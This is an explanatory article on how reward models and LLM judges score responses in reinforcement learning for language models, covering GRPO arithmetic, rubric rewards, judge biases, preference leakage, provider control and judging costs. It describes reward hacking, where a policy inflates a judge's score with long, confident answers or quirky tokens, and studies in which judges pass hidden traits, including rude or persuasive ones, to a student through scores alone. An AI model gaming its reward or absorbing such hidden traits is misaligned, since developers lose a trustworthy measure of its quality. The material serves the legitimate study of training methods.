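# Reward models and judge models as a bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models

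## How a judge supplies the reward in language-model training

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples to imitate. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, which is given a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually start this stage after pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers from people or other models.

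A few lines of code can supply the reward for a sum or a short program. No such code exists for a medical explanation, an essay or a research summary, so a second model has to score the answer. Any model whose scores or verdicts serve as the reward is a judge.

Early judges stood in for people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method behind ChatGPT, describes three steps: developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a scoring model to them, then optimize the first model against the scoring model. After OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, much of the effort moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Judges became important again when developers tried to apply the same method to subjects without an answer key.

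### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows plainly what the judge contributes. One step runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. Sampling is random, so the responses differ. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).
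3. The judge scores every response.
4. The algorithm compares each score with the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than its group.
5. The algorithm changes the policy's weights. Tokens in a response with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in a response with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

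Then the loop starts again with the changed policy. For a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If the judge gives four of eight responses to a prompt a 1 and the other four a 0, the mean score is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Without the tiny ε, the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for the four accepted responses and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for the four rejected ones. This calculation of the standard deviation divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Software that divides by the group size minus one gets a standard deviation of about 0.53 and advantages of about ±0.94. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of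 divisor, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that determine how informative the estimate is.

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, the mean reward falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33, so that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38. If the judge accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

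A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. Without the division, the lone success above would have an advantage of +0.875. Lambert notes that omitting it has a drawback, because the prompt with the lone success may be exactly the hard problem from which the policy has most to learn.

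Because the formula subtracts the group's mean, only score differences within the group matter, so a judge that scores every response to a prompt 0.2 too high does not affect training. The score is also very coarse, because in the standard form every token of a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a bad paragraph in a good answer.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, compares rewards with predictions from a separate value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory a value model would need. Both algorithms clip the update, so once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the objective.

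### Four sources of reward

| Source | Reads | Returns | Usable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and response | One number | Preference data exist for similar prompts and responses |
| Generative judge | Written instructions, the prompt, one or more responses | Text that contains a score or verdict | Someone can put the standard into words and a capable model can apply it |
| Rubric judge | Prompt, response, weighted criteria | A verdict or probability for each criterion, which a formula combines into one number | Quality breaks down into points that a judge can check separately |
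| Rule-based checker | Response, plus an answer key or tests | Usually 1 or 0 | A program can recognize a correct answer |

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into the probability that the chosen response y_c beats the rejected response y_r on prompt x:

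$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so most of the training signal comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. GRPO removes any such constant when it subtracts the group mean. *DeepSeekMath* notes that comparing responses within a group suits a reward model trained on comparisons.

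Some reward models depart from this design. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pairwise version that takes two responses together and estimates the difference in reward directly. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the whole answer. All these models are fast because they process the text once without generating any.

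A generative judge needs no new training. The developer gives a language model instructions, the prompt, and the responses to judge. The instructions for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, ask the model to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, ignore the answers' order and length, and end with a code for the winner or a tie, which a program then extracts. Strong judges often reason at length before giving a verdict.

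Whether this makes them better judges depends on the test. Lambert reports that generative judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found that a generative judge did much better on the hard subset of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small changes in content despite misleading style. DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned before each verdict, was right 78.9% of the time, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model, was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two findings are compatible if reward models do well on material that resembles their training data and badly elsewhere, which is roughly Xu and colleagues' explanation.

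Rubric judging splits the judge's question into separate criteria. In an example from Lambert's book, a user requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric has ten criteria, including whether the response names exactly five artifacts, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the language is engaging. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) studied medicine and science, where rubrics by human experts are scarce, and used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write 7 to 20 items per prompt from reference answers. Some items describe pitfalls to avoid.

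*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how the verdicts become a reward. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, negative for a pitfall, and let g_k be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

With weights of 5, 3, 1 and −1, a response that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and avoids the pitfall scores (5 + 3 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.9. If it fell into the pitfall, it would score 0.8.

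A judge can give a verdict without writing it out. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge one criterion at a time and compares three ways of getting the answer: a written verdict, the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and a small classifier that works on the model's internal state. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check the criteria that a program can settle and a language model only for the rest. The reward for those remaining criteria is what *Autorubric* (2026) calls interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. A developer can see which criterion a response failed, but the verdict is still a model's judgment.

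Rule-based checkers avoid that problem where they apply. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, the policy puts its final answer in a marked box, and the checker extracts the 77 with a short pattern search and compares it with the key. For a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the code on known inputs and usually gives a 1 only if every test passes. A proof assistant such as Lean checks formal proofs. These programs need little compute and no preference data, but they do make mistakes. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Some developers therefore use a language model as a judge to compare the answer with the key.

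### Why the judge runs throughout training

In reinforcement learning, the judge has to score responses during training, because the policy does not write them until then. At every step of the GRPO procedure in *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy produces new responses and the reward model scores each one. In supervised fine-tuning, and in the usual form of direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, the judging can be finished before training begins.

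An experiment in the same paper suggests that fresh responses are worth the extra work. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, one using answers from the initial model and the other using answers from the model as it changed. The two performed about equally well early in training, but once the model had moved well away from its starting point, the version trained on fresh answers did clearly better on both benchmarks. Fresh responses have to be scored continually, and a single pass over the paper's 144,000 training questions, at 64 responses each, would take about 9.2 million scores.

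A reward model can go out of date as the policy improves, because the policy begins to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of its training method that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's recent output, mixed with 10% of older data.

Constant use also exposes the judge's weaknesses through reward hacking, in which the policy raises the judge's score without improving what the developers wanted the score to measure. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens that the policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. The policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, so the fault is in the score rather than in ordinary overfitting. A typical sign is a training reward that keeps climbing while an independent measure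 of quality levels off and then falls.

The usual brake is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and with the penalty the objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π_θ is the policy, π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A simple estimate averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the sampled text. A response ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model enters that average as ln 10, or about 2.3. *DeepSeekMath* used a related estimator, set β to 0.04 and placed the term in the loss, whereas the standard PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward at each token.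 The penalty carries no information about quality, so it restrains useful changes along with harmful ones. Lambert considers some over-optimization unavoidable wherever the reward comes from a learned model.

### Where the judge holds a run back

A judge can limit a training run if its verdicts are poor, slow or expensive to get, or if access to the model is restricted.

The judge's quality limits what the policy can learn. If the judge cannot distinguish a sound argument from one that is merely plausible, both get the same score and the same advantage, and more training will not teach the policy to prefer the sound one. The harm from wrong verdicts depends on their pattern. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, by a factor J (the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate), while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin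 the run.

Judging speed matters because the algorithm cannot compute a group's advantages until it has the group's scores. Xu and colleagues warn that a judge that reasons before each verdict can take many times longer than a reward model, even with ample hardware. They call its direct use during training intractable, which is too strong as a general claim because rubric-based runs call generative judges at every step. Xie and colleagues trained one policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts and another with a classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger judge used 10.7 times as much judging time.

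Many rubric-based runs use closed models as judges, which outsiders can reach only through the provider's service. Xie and colleagues point out that exact reproduction then depends on the provider keeping one fixed version available. Developers cannot save a copy of such a judge, so once the provider withdraws that version, outsiders can no longer compute the same reward.

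## Why the judge is often a large closed model, and who then controls the reward

Developers accept this dependence because the other ways of scoring open-ended answers are slower or take more preparation. People cannot keep up with a training run. If they took a minute per score, the 9.2 million scores for one pass over the *DeepSeekMath* questions would take 153,600 hours, or about 77 years of full-time work. Training would also have to pause at every step until they had finished scoring.

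Developers who want human judgment therefore collect a modest amount of it once and train a reward model on it. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has 7,118 pairs of responses. No set of that size can cover everything a policy might write, and numerical ratings are scarcer still, because they take more labor and more precise instructions. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) assumes more comparisons from an AI evaluator than from people, because AI labels are relatively inexpensive. It separates the probability that a person prefers a given response from the probability that the evaluator does, because the two may differ.

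A prompted language model needs no such data, and its grading standard is easy to change. If a developer decides to reward brevity as well as accuracy, adding a sentence to the prompt may be enough, whereas a reward model would need new preference pairs and further training.

Large judges also seem to handle unfamiliar responses better. On the hard part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 32 points higher than Skywork's reward model, which scored 46.6%. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad responses, which makes nine comparisons per prompt and 11,943 in all. Xu and colleagues' own pairwise reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did no better than Skywork's on the hard part, and its results by subject show where a large judge helps.

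| RM-Bench pairs ranked correctly | Xu and colleagues' 8B reward model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 91.3% |
| Hard | 44.9% | 78.9% |
| Mathematics | 59.5% | 95.7% |
| Code | 54.2% | 87.8% |
| Chat | 67.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 92.0% |

The benefit of a large judge depends heavily on what the policy writes. The large judge led the small model by more than 30 points in mathematics and code, but by less than one point in safety. On RewardBench, an easier test, the small model was slightly ahead in ordinary chat (95.8% to 95.5%).

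None of this requires a closed model, since DeepSeek-R1 has open weights. The figures support using a large judge that reasons, but they cannot separate the effect of size from that of reasoning, because R1 has both. Developers have other reasons to choose closed models. Xie and colleagues say that rubric-based projects rely on proprietary services or large generative judges to maintain the quality of judgments. Convenience probably matters too, since customers of a service do not have to host the model, while R1 needs "huge computational resources to host", according to Xu and colleagues. Closed judges need not be large, either. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the economy versions of their lines, have both served as training judges.

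### From human labels to model labels

The practice began as a way to save on human labels. Xu and colleagues cite *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, among the early examples. In it, a model compared responses against written principles, and its choices replaced human judgments about harmfulness. In 2023, the MT-Bench paper gave the wider method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". UltraFeedback, a public collection of model responses with ratings from GPT-4, appeared the same year. *FairJudge* (2026) cites it as an example of the large AI-feedback datasets that let developers supervise preferences at scale. With such a dataset, a developer could train on GPT-4's ratings without calling GPT-4.

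A small judge can also depend on a closed model's provider. Xie and colleagues' classifier, for instance, ran on local hardware but was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The provider doesn't control a run that uses such a classifier, but its model's verdicts have already determined what counts as meeting a criterion. This dependence is milder than calling the provider at every step, because the developer can keep the labels, publish them and compare them with people's judgments, even after the model is withdrawn. The problem returns when the policy starts to write responses unlike the labeled ones, because new labels have to come from whatever version the provider still offers.

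A closed model may also have supplied the ratings used to evaluate a judge. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters to predict numerical scores and measured how well the predictions correlated with the scores in four benchmarks. In three of the four, the target score is an average of several ratings from people or from GPT-4. The largest judge reached an average correlation of 0.71 across the four benchmarks. Where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, a high correlation means agreement with GPT-4, so a judge that had copied one of GPT-4's quirks would score higher for it.

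### Telling a judge's tastes from quality

A judge's score reflects the quality of a response and whatever else the judge favors, but the developer wants to reward only quality. Outsiders can separate the two, even for a closed model, by changing one feature of a response and keeping its content the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026), an evaluation of ways to reduce bias, presented the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, and the fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The percentages are rough with so few pairs and annotators, but a gap this large between the four judges and the people is hard to explain by readability. The four judges came from Google, Anthropic and Meta,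 so the preference is not limited to closed models.

Judges can also favor responses from other models in their own family, meaning models from the same line of development. To avoid mistaking better responses for favoritism, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) held the responding model fixed and compared the support it got from different judges. In all four families, the model got more support from the judge of its own family than from the others, by 0.034 to 0.084 on the paper's measure. No judge scored its own text. Familiarity may be part of the explanation, since responses from the same family had an average log-probability per token 0.69 higher than responses from other families, which makes each token about twice as probable.

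Testing for familiarity takes more than a judge's verdicts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for it in five open reward models. Text that one language model finds probable is often text that all of them find probable, so they measured how characteristic a response y to prompt x is of a particular model m:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

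Here s is the log-probability that a model assigns to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes, and the median is taken over the other models in a panel of ten. A high value means that the response is much more typical of m than of the other models. Fein and colleagues then correlated this value with the rewards for 4,800 responses. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, which is around 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked responses. For some individual models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. A policy that happens to write in the favored style would therefore get some reward for its style, regardless of content.

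The panel consisted of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models because the calculation needs the probability of every token in a given text. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models also respond to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose responses are common in preference data, but they could not test this without those models' output probabilities. They also developed a repair for simpler biases, such as a preference for length. It removes a direction from the reward model's internal state before the model computes the score, so it works only if the developer has access to the model's internals. A developer using a closed judge can still find a bias from its outputs, but can do little about it except change the prompt, correct the scores afterward or switch judges.

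Training data are even harder to examine, and open weights do not reveal them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Leakage* that most developers do not disclose their training data. An outsider therefore cannot rule out that a judge and a policy learned from the same third model and share its habits.

### How the tastes reach the policy

These preferences can distort a ranking, and in reinforcement learning the policy also changes to suit them. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper with the same main title) by changing only the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and scientific questions under five judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and gpt-oss-120b), using the same rubrics and grading prompt each time. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers,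 the untrained model scored 0.257 and the five trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as training at all. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with an answer key, the policies scored between 0.345 and 0.406.

The policies also differed in how long their answers became. The next table gives results for four of the judges on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The evaluation cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, roughly 4,000 characters.

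| Judge during training | Weights | Score | Mean length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Closed | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |

The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge scored worse than the model it started from. The cutoff probably accounts for much of this, because all five policies beat the starting model when the limit was 8,192 tokens. But the rubrics were identical, so the difference between 16% and 97% came from the judges. A length penalty brought the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini back to an average of 1,815 characters and raised its score to 0.314. A bias this visible is easy to correct once someone has measured it.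 The HealthBench scores also depend on a closed model, since GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

Li and colleagues measured how much a judge favors models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned copies of a small pretrained model on each set of answers, and had the same three models judge contests between the resulting students. For each pair of students, the judges are their two teachers. A student's excess is the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges. A student that wins 60% of its contests under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge averages 50%, so its excess is 20%. The leakage score for the pair is the mean of the two excesses.

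For students built on Mistral-7B, the leakage score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias depends on which models are paired. The judges did about as well as guessing when asked whether a text came from their own student, so recognition does not explain the bias. Style explains part of it, since leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

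These students had imitated their teacher's text, which a policy in reinforcement learning never receives. A further experiment was closer to judging, because the teachers only chose between two responses and the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimization. Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was then 5.2%. This suggests that preferences do pass through labels, but far more weakly than through text. The figure comes from one small student model and one pair of judges, and the labels were fixed, unlike the scores in GRPO.

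Two studies of "subliminal learning" removed meaning from the responses altogether, to find out whether scores alone can carry a preference unrelated to the task. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. One copy, the student, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The other, the judge, had an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal. For each sequence the researchers computed

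$$\Delta s = \log p(\text{sequence} \mid \text{animal instruction}) - \log p(\text{sequence} \mid \text{neutral instruction})$$

and labeled the sequence with the highest value as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then trained the student on these pairs and asked it multiple-choice questions about its favorite animal. With cats as the target, direct preference optimization raised the student's preference by 5.47 points relative to a control, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.87. The results were uneven across animals, with pandas the weakest case. Subtracting the neutral score also made the effect easier to produce, because it removed everything in the judgment except the bias.

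Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the judge's full score and trained with GRPO. Their students, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and the reward was the probability that the judge assigned to the list. Each judge was a copy of the student's base model, with a system prompt or fine-tuning that made it prefer one animal. Because training changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals, Kim and Choi compared each run with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a different favorite animal.

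They explain the transfer with an approximation for a single training step. Let B be the student's preference for the first animal over the second, measured as the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two names. Let A_i be the advantage of list i, and let k_i measure how much more probable list i becomes when the student's weights move in the direction that raises B. Then

$$\Delta B \propto \sum_i A_i\, k_i$$

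The preference moves toward the first animal if the judge gives high scores to lists with a positive k. Judges with a favorite animal tended to rank syllables higher when the syllables shared letters with its name, and raising the probability of those letters made the name more likely. For lists of numbers, the judges' rankings differed by the size of the numbers.

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students produced too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference shifted toward the judge's favorite by a statistically reliable amount. The shifts were small. A transfer score of 0.035, which is within the observed range, means that the ratio of the two names' likelihoods differed by about 7% between the paired runs, and in several of the 17 combinations the animal the student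 named hardly changed. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. They then replaced the animal preferences with a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers and found that such undesirable traits could also reach the student's answers.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. A developer who trains a Qwen policy with a GPT or Claude judge therefore has less reason to worry about this hidden transfer than one who uses a second copy of the policy's own base model, which is easy with open weights. Scoring a text by its probability also differs from grading it against a rubric, and neither study tested a judge that reads a rubric and writes a verdict during GRPO. For a typical rubric-based run, the preferences that Liu and colleagues observed are the more pressing problem, since they visibly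 changed the answers and appeared with both open and closed judges.

### What the provider decides

A developer who uses a closed judge writes the rubric and the prompt, but the provider decides which version of the model processes them, what output the service returns and who may use it.

What comes back limits the choice of reward formula. Liu and colleagues tried to make ratings on a five-point scale more informative by reading the probability p(k) that the judge assigned to each rating k, and not just the rating it wrote. From these probabilities they computed an expected rating E and a confidence c:

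$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k), \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E)^2\,p(k)}$$

A judge that puts 60% probability on a rating of 4 and 40% on a rating of 3 would write "4", but its expected rating is 3.6 and its confidence is 0.81. With these values, GRPO can distinguish this response from one that the judge rated 4 with certainty. The services for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 returned the necessary probabilities, but Gemini's did not, so the researchers had to use its whole-number ratings, which the formula treats as completely certain. Methods that read a judge's internal state, such as Xie and colleagues' classifier, cannot be used with any closed model.

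Providers also retire old versions. Li and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 as one of the judges in their main experiment on preference leakage, but it was no longer available when they tested the effect of style, so they used Gemini 2.0 instead. In an evaluation, changing the judge makes new results harder to compare with old ones. During training, it would change the reward. The same response might score 0.8 before the change and 0.7 after it, so a rise or fall in the reward curve could come from the policy, the judge or both. A developer can estimate the shift by having both versions score the same stored responses, but only while the provider still offers both.

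Permission is the most basic of these controls. Anthropic's statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek's share, over 150,000 exchanges, included rubric-based grading tasks that made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

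Anthropic, which made this allegation, competes with the accused laboratories. It said it had identified them with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence, and had used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek. It described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records.

If the count is right, 150,000 exchanges is a small number for a judge in a large run. Even if every exchange had graded one response, they would cover only one pass over fewer than 19,000 prompts, with eight responses to each, and the total also included requests for other purposes, such as written-out reasoning. Xu and colleagues' academic experiment scored around 80,000 responses, four for each of about 20,000 prompts. The alleged traffic would fit an experiment of that size, or the labeling of data to train DeepSeek's own reward model, but it falls far short of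 the millions of scores in a run like the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

Anthropic said that the traffic broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions. It offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security, so a laboratory in China cannot legitimately pay to use Claude as a judge. Anthropic also says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards US companies build against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that distillation by foreign laboratories undermines the purpose of US export controls on chips. It does not object to distillation itself, which laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

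These arguments apply more strongly to training on copied answers than to training on grades. A model trained on Claude's written reasoning learns that reasoning directly, whereas a policy trained with GRPO gets only numbers from the judge. Whether the policy ends up with safeguards depends largely on what the rubric rewards. Still, a provider has some reason to treat grading as a transfer of capability, because a judge that can tell a correct proof from a plausible but wrong one helps a policy find correct proofs, even if the judge never writes one.

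Anthropic's countermeasures against illicit distillation could also affect ordinary customers. It lists high volumes of repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training among the signs of an attack. A rubric-based run sends thousands of nearly identical grading prompts, so it looks much the same to the provider whether or not the customer has permission. The company has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, and it is developing safeguards meant to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers. But a customer who uses the outputs as a reward would find it hard to tell whether such a safeguard had changed the scores. Anyone who plans a long run on a closed judge should get the provider's agreement to that specific use beforehand and periodically rescore a fixed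 set of reference responses.

### Open-weight judges as an alternative

Open weights remove most of the provider's control, although how much depends on who runs the model.

| Arrangement | Can the developer keep the exact judge? | What the developer can examine | Who can cut off the judge during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its owner's service | No | Its text, and token probabilities if the service returns them | The owner |
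| Open-weight model on another company's servers | Yes, by downloading it | Whatever the host returns, or the whole model after downloading | The host, until the developer moves elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on the developer's own machines | Yes | The whole model, though seldom its training data | No outside company |
| Small judge trained on a closed model's labels | Yes, together with the labels | The whole small judge, but not how the closed model reached its labels | No outside company, until the developer needs new labels |

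An open-weight judge need not produce a worse policy. Liu and colleagues' policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge scored 0.338 on the full HealthBench evaluation, compared with 0.339 for the best of the five policies and 0.296 for the one trained with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. But gpt-oss-120b, whose policy did badly when the evaluation cut off long answers, is also an open-weight model. Open weights don't indicate whether a judge suits a particular rubric, and a short trial run with two or three candidates would be a better guide than their size or owner. Both closed judges were low-cost models, so the comparison does not show how a policy would perform if trained with the strongest closed models.

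A team needs suitable hardware to run its own judge. Xu and colleagues ran their 8-billion-parameter reward model on four A100 graphics processors but sent the difficult comparisons to a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on remote servers. A team without such servers can rent an open-weight judge from a hosting company, but then depends on that company for speed and availability. The team can still save the weights and run the same judge elsewhere if the host closes or drops the model.

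## Estimating what the judge costs in money and time

Whether a team rents servers or pays a provider by the token, its budget starts with the number of times the run will call the judge. For a rubric judge that marks one criterion per call, the number of calls is

$$N = P \times G \times K \times S$$

where P is the number of prompts per step, G the number of responses per prompt, K the average number of criteria and S the number of training steps. A run with 64 prompts per step, 8 responses to each, 7.5 criteria and 500 steps makes 64 × 8 × 7.5 × 500 = 1.92 million calls, or 3,840 per step. A judge that gives each response one overall score makes 256,000.

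Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), and output usually costs several times more. With t for tokens per call and p for the price per million tokens, the bill is

$$C = N \times \frac{t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Each call includes the grading instructions, the user's prompt, the response and the criterion, which might come to 1,500 tokens. A short verdict takes about 50 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, input for the run costs $5,760 and output costs $960, for a total of $6,720. If the judge reasons first and writes 1,000 tokens per call, output costs $19,200 and the total is $24,960.

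The two prices are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic. List prices change often and differ widely between models, so a real budget needs the provider's current rates for the exact version. The token counts should come from a pilot of ten or twenty steps. They also need some allowance for growth, because answers can become much longer during training, as they did in Liu and colleagues' runs. If responses grew by 600 tokens, input for the example run would cost up to $2,304 more.

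### What changes the bill

Most of the 1,500 input tokens are the same in every call about one response. If the criterion takes up 100 of them, the judge rereads the other 1,400 for each criterion. The developer can avoid paying full price for this repetition by putting all the criteria into one call or by using prefix caching, in which the server stores its processing of a text's opening and reuses it when another call begins with the same text. The next table assumes, again for illustration, that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

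| Arrangement | 50 output tokens per criterion | 1,000 output tokens per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | $6,720 | $24,960 |
| One criterion per call, with caching | $2,527 | $20,767 |
| All criteria in one call | $2,061 | $20,301 |

Caching saves nearly as much as merging the calls and keeps the verdicts separate. That may matter for quality, since when a judge marks a whole list at once, its verdict on one criterion could affect the next. For caching to work, the criterion must come last in the prompt, after everything the calls share. The first call about a response should also go out slightly before the others, or the server will have nothing stored when they arrive.

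Neither method helps much when the judge reasons at length, because output then makes up more than three quarters of the original bill. Limiting the judge to 200 tokens per criterion would cut the bill from $24,960 to $9,600. A judge that marked all the criteria after a single 1,000-token passage of reasoning would cost $3,661. Short verdicts leave little to save on output, since cutting them from 50 tokens to one would reduce the $6,720 bill by only $941.

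### Paying for a better verdict

A developer can also spend more per response by choosing a stronger judge, letting it reason longer or asking it several times. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps when judging agents that operate a computer. They collected 1,019 recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers, and people labeled each one a success or a failure. The judges read the agent's written reasoning and actions along with the last five screenshots.

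Marking the whole set once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or 9.8 and 4.4 cents per recording. Both judges were right almost 90% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 69.7% and 67.3% on the hard part, which consists of 284 recordings that were mostly difficult for the human labelers too. About 70% of these recordings are failures, so a program that always answered "fail" would do as well as the better judge. Unlike that program, both judges could partly tell successes from failures, correctly identifying roughly two thirds or more of each. The best judge that cost under $3 for the full set scored 57.0% on the hard part.

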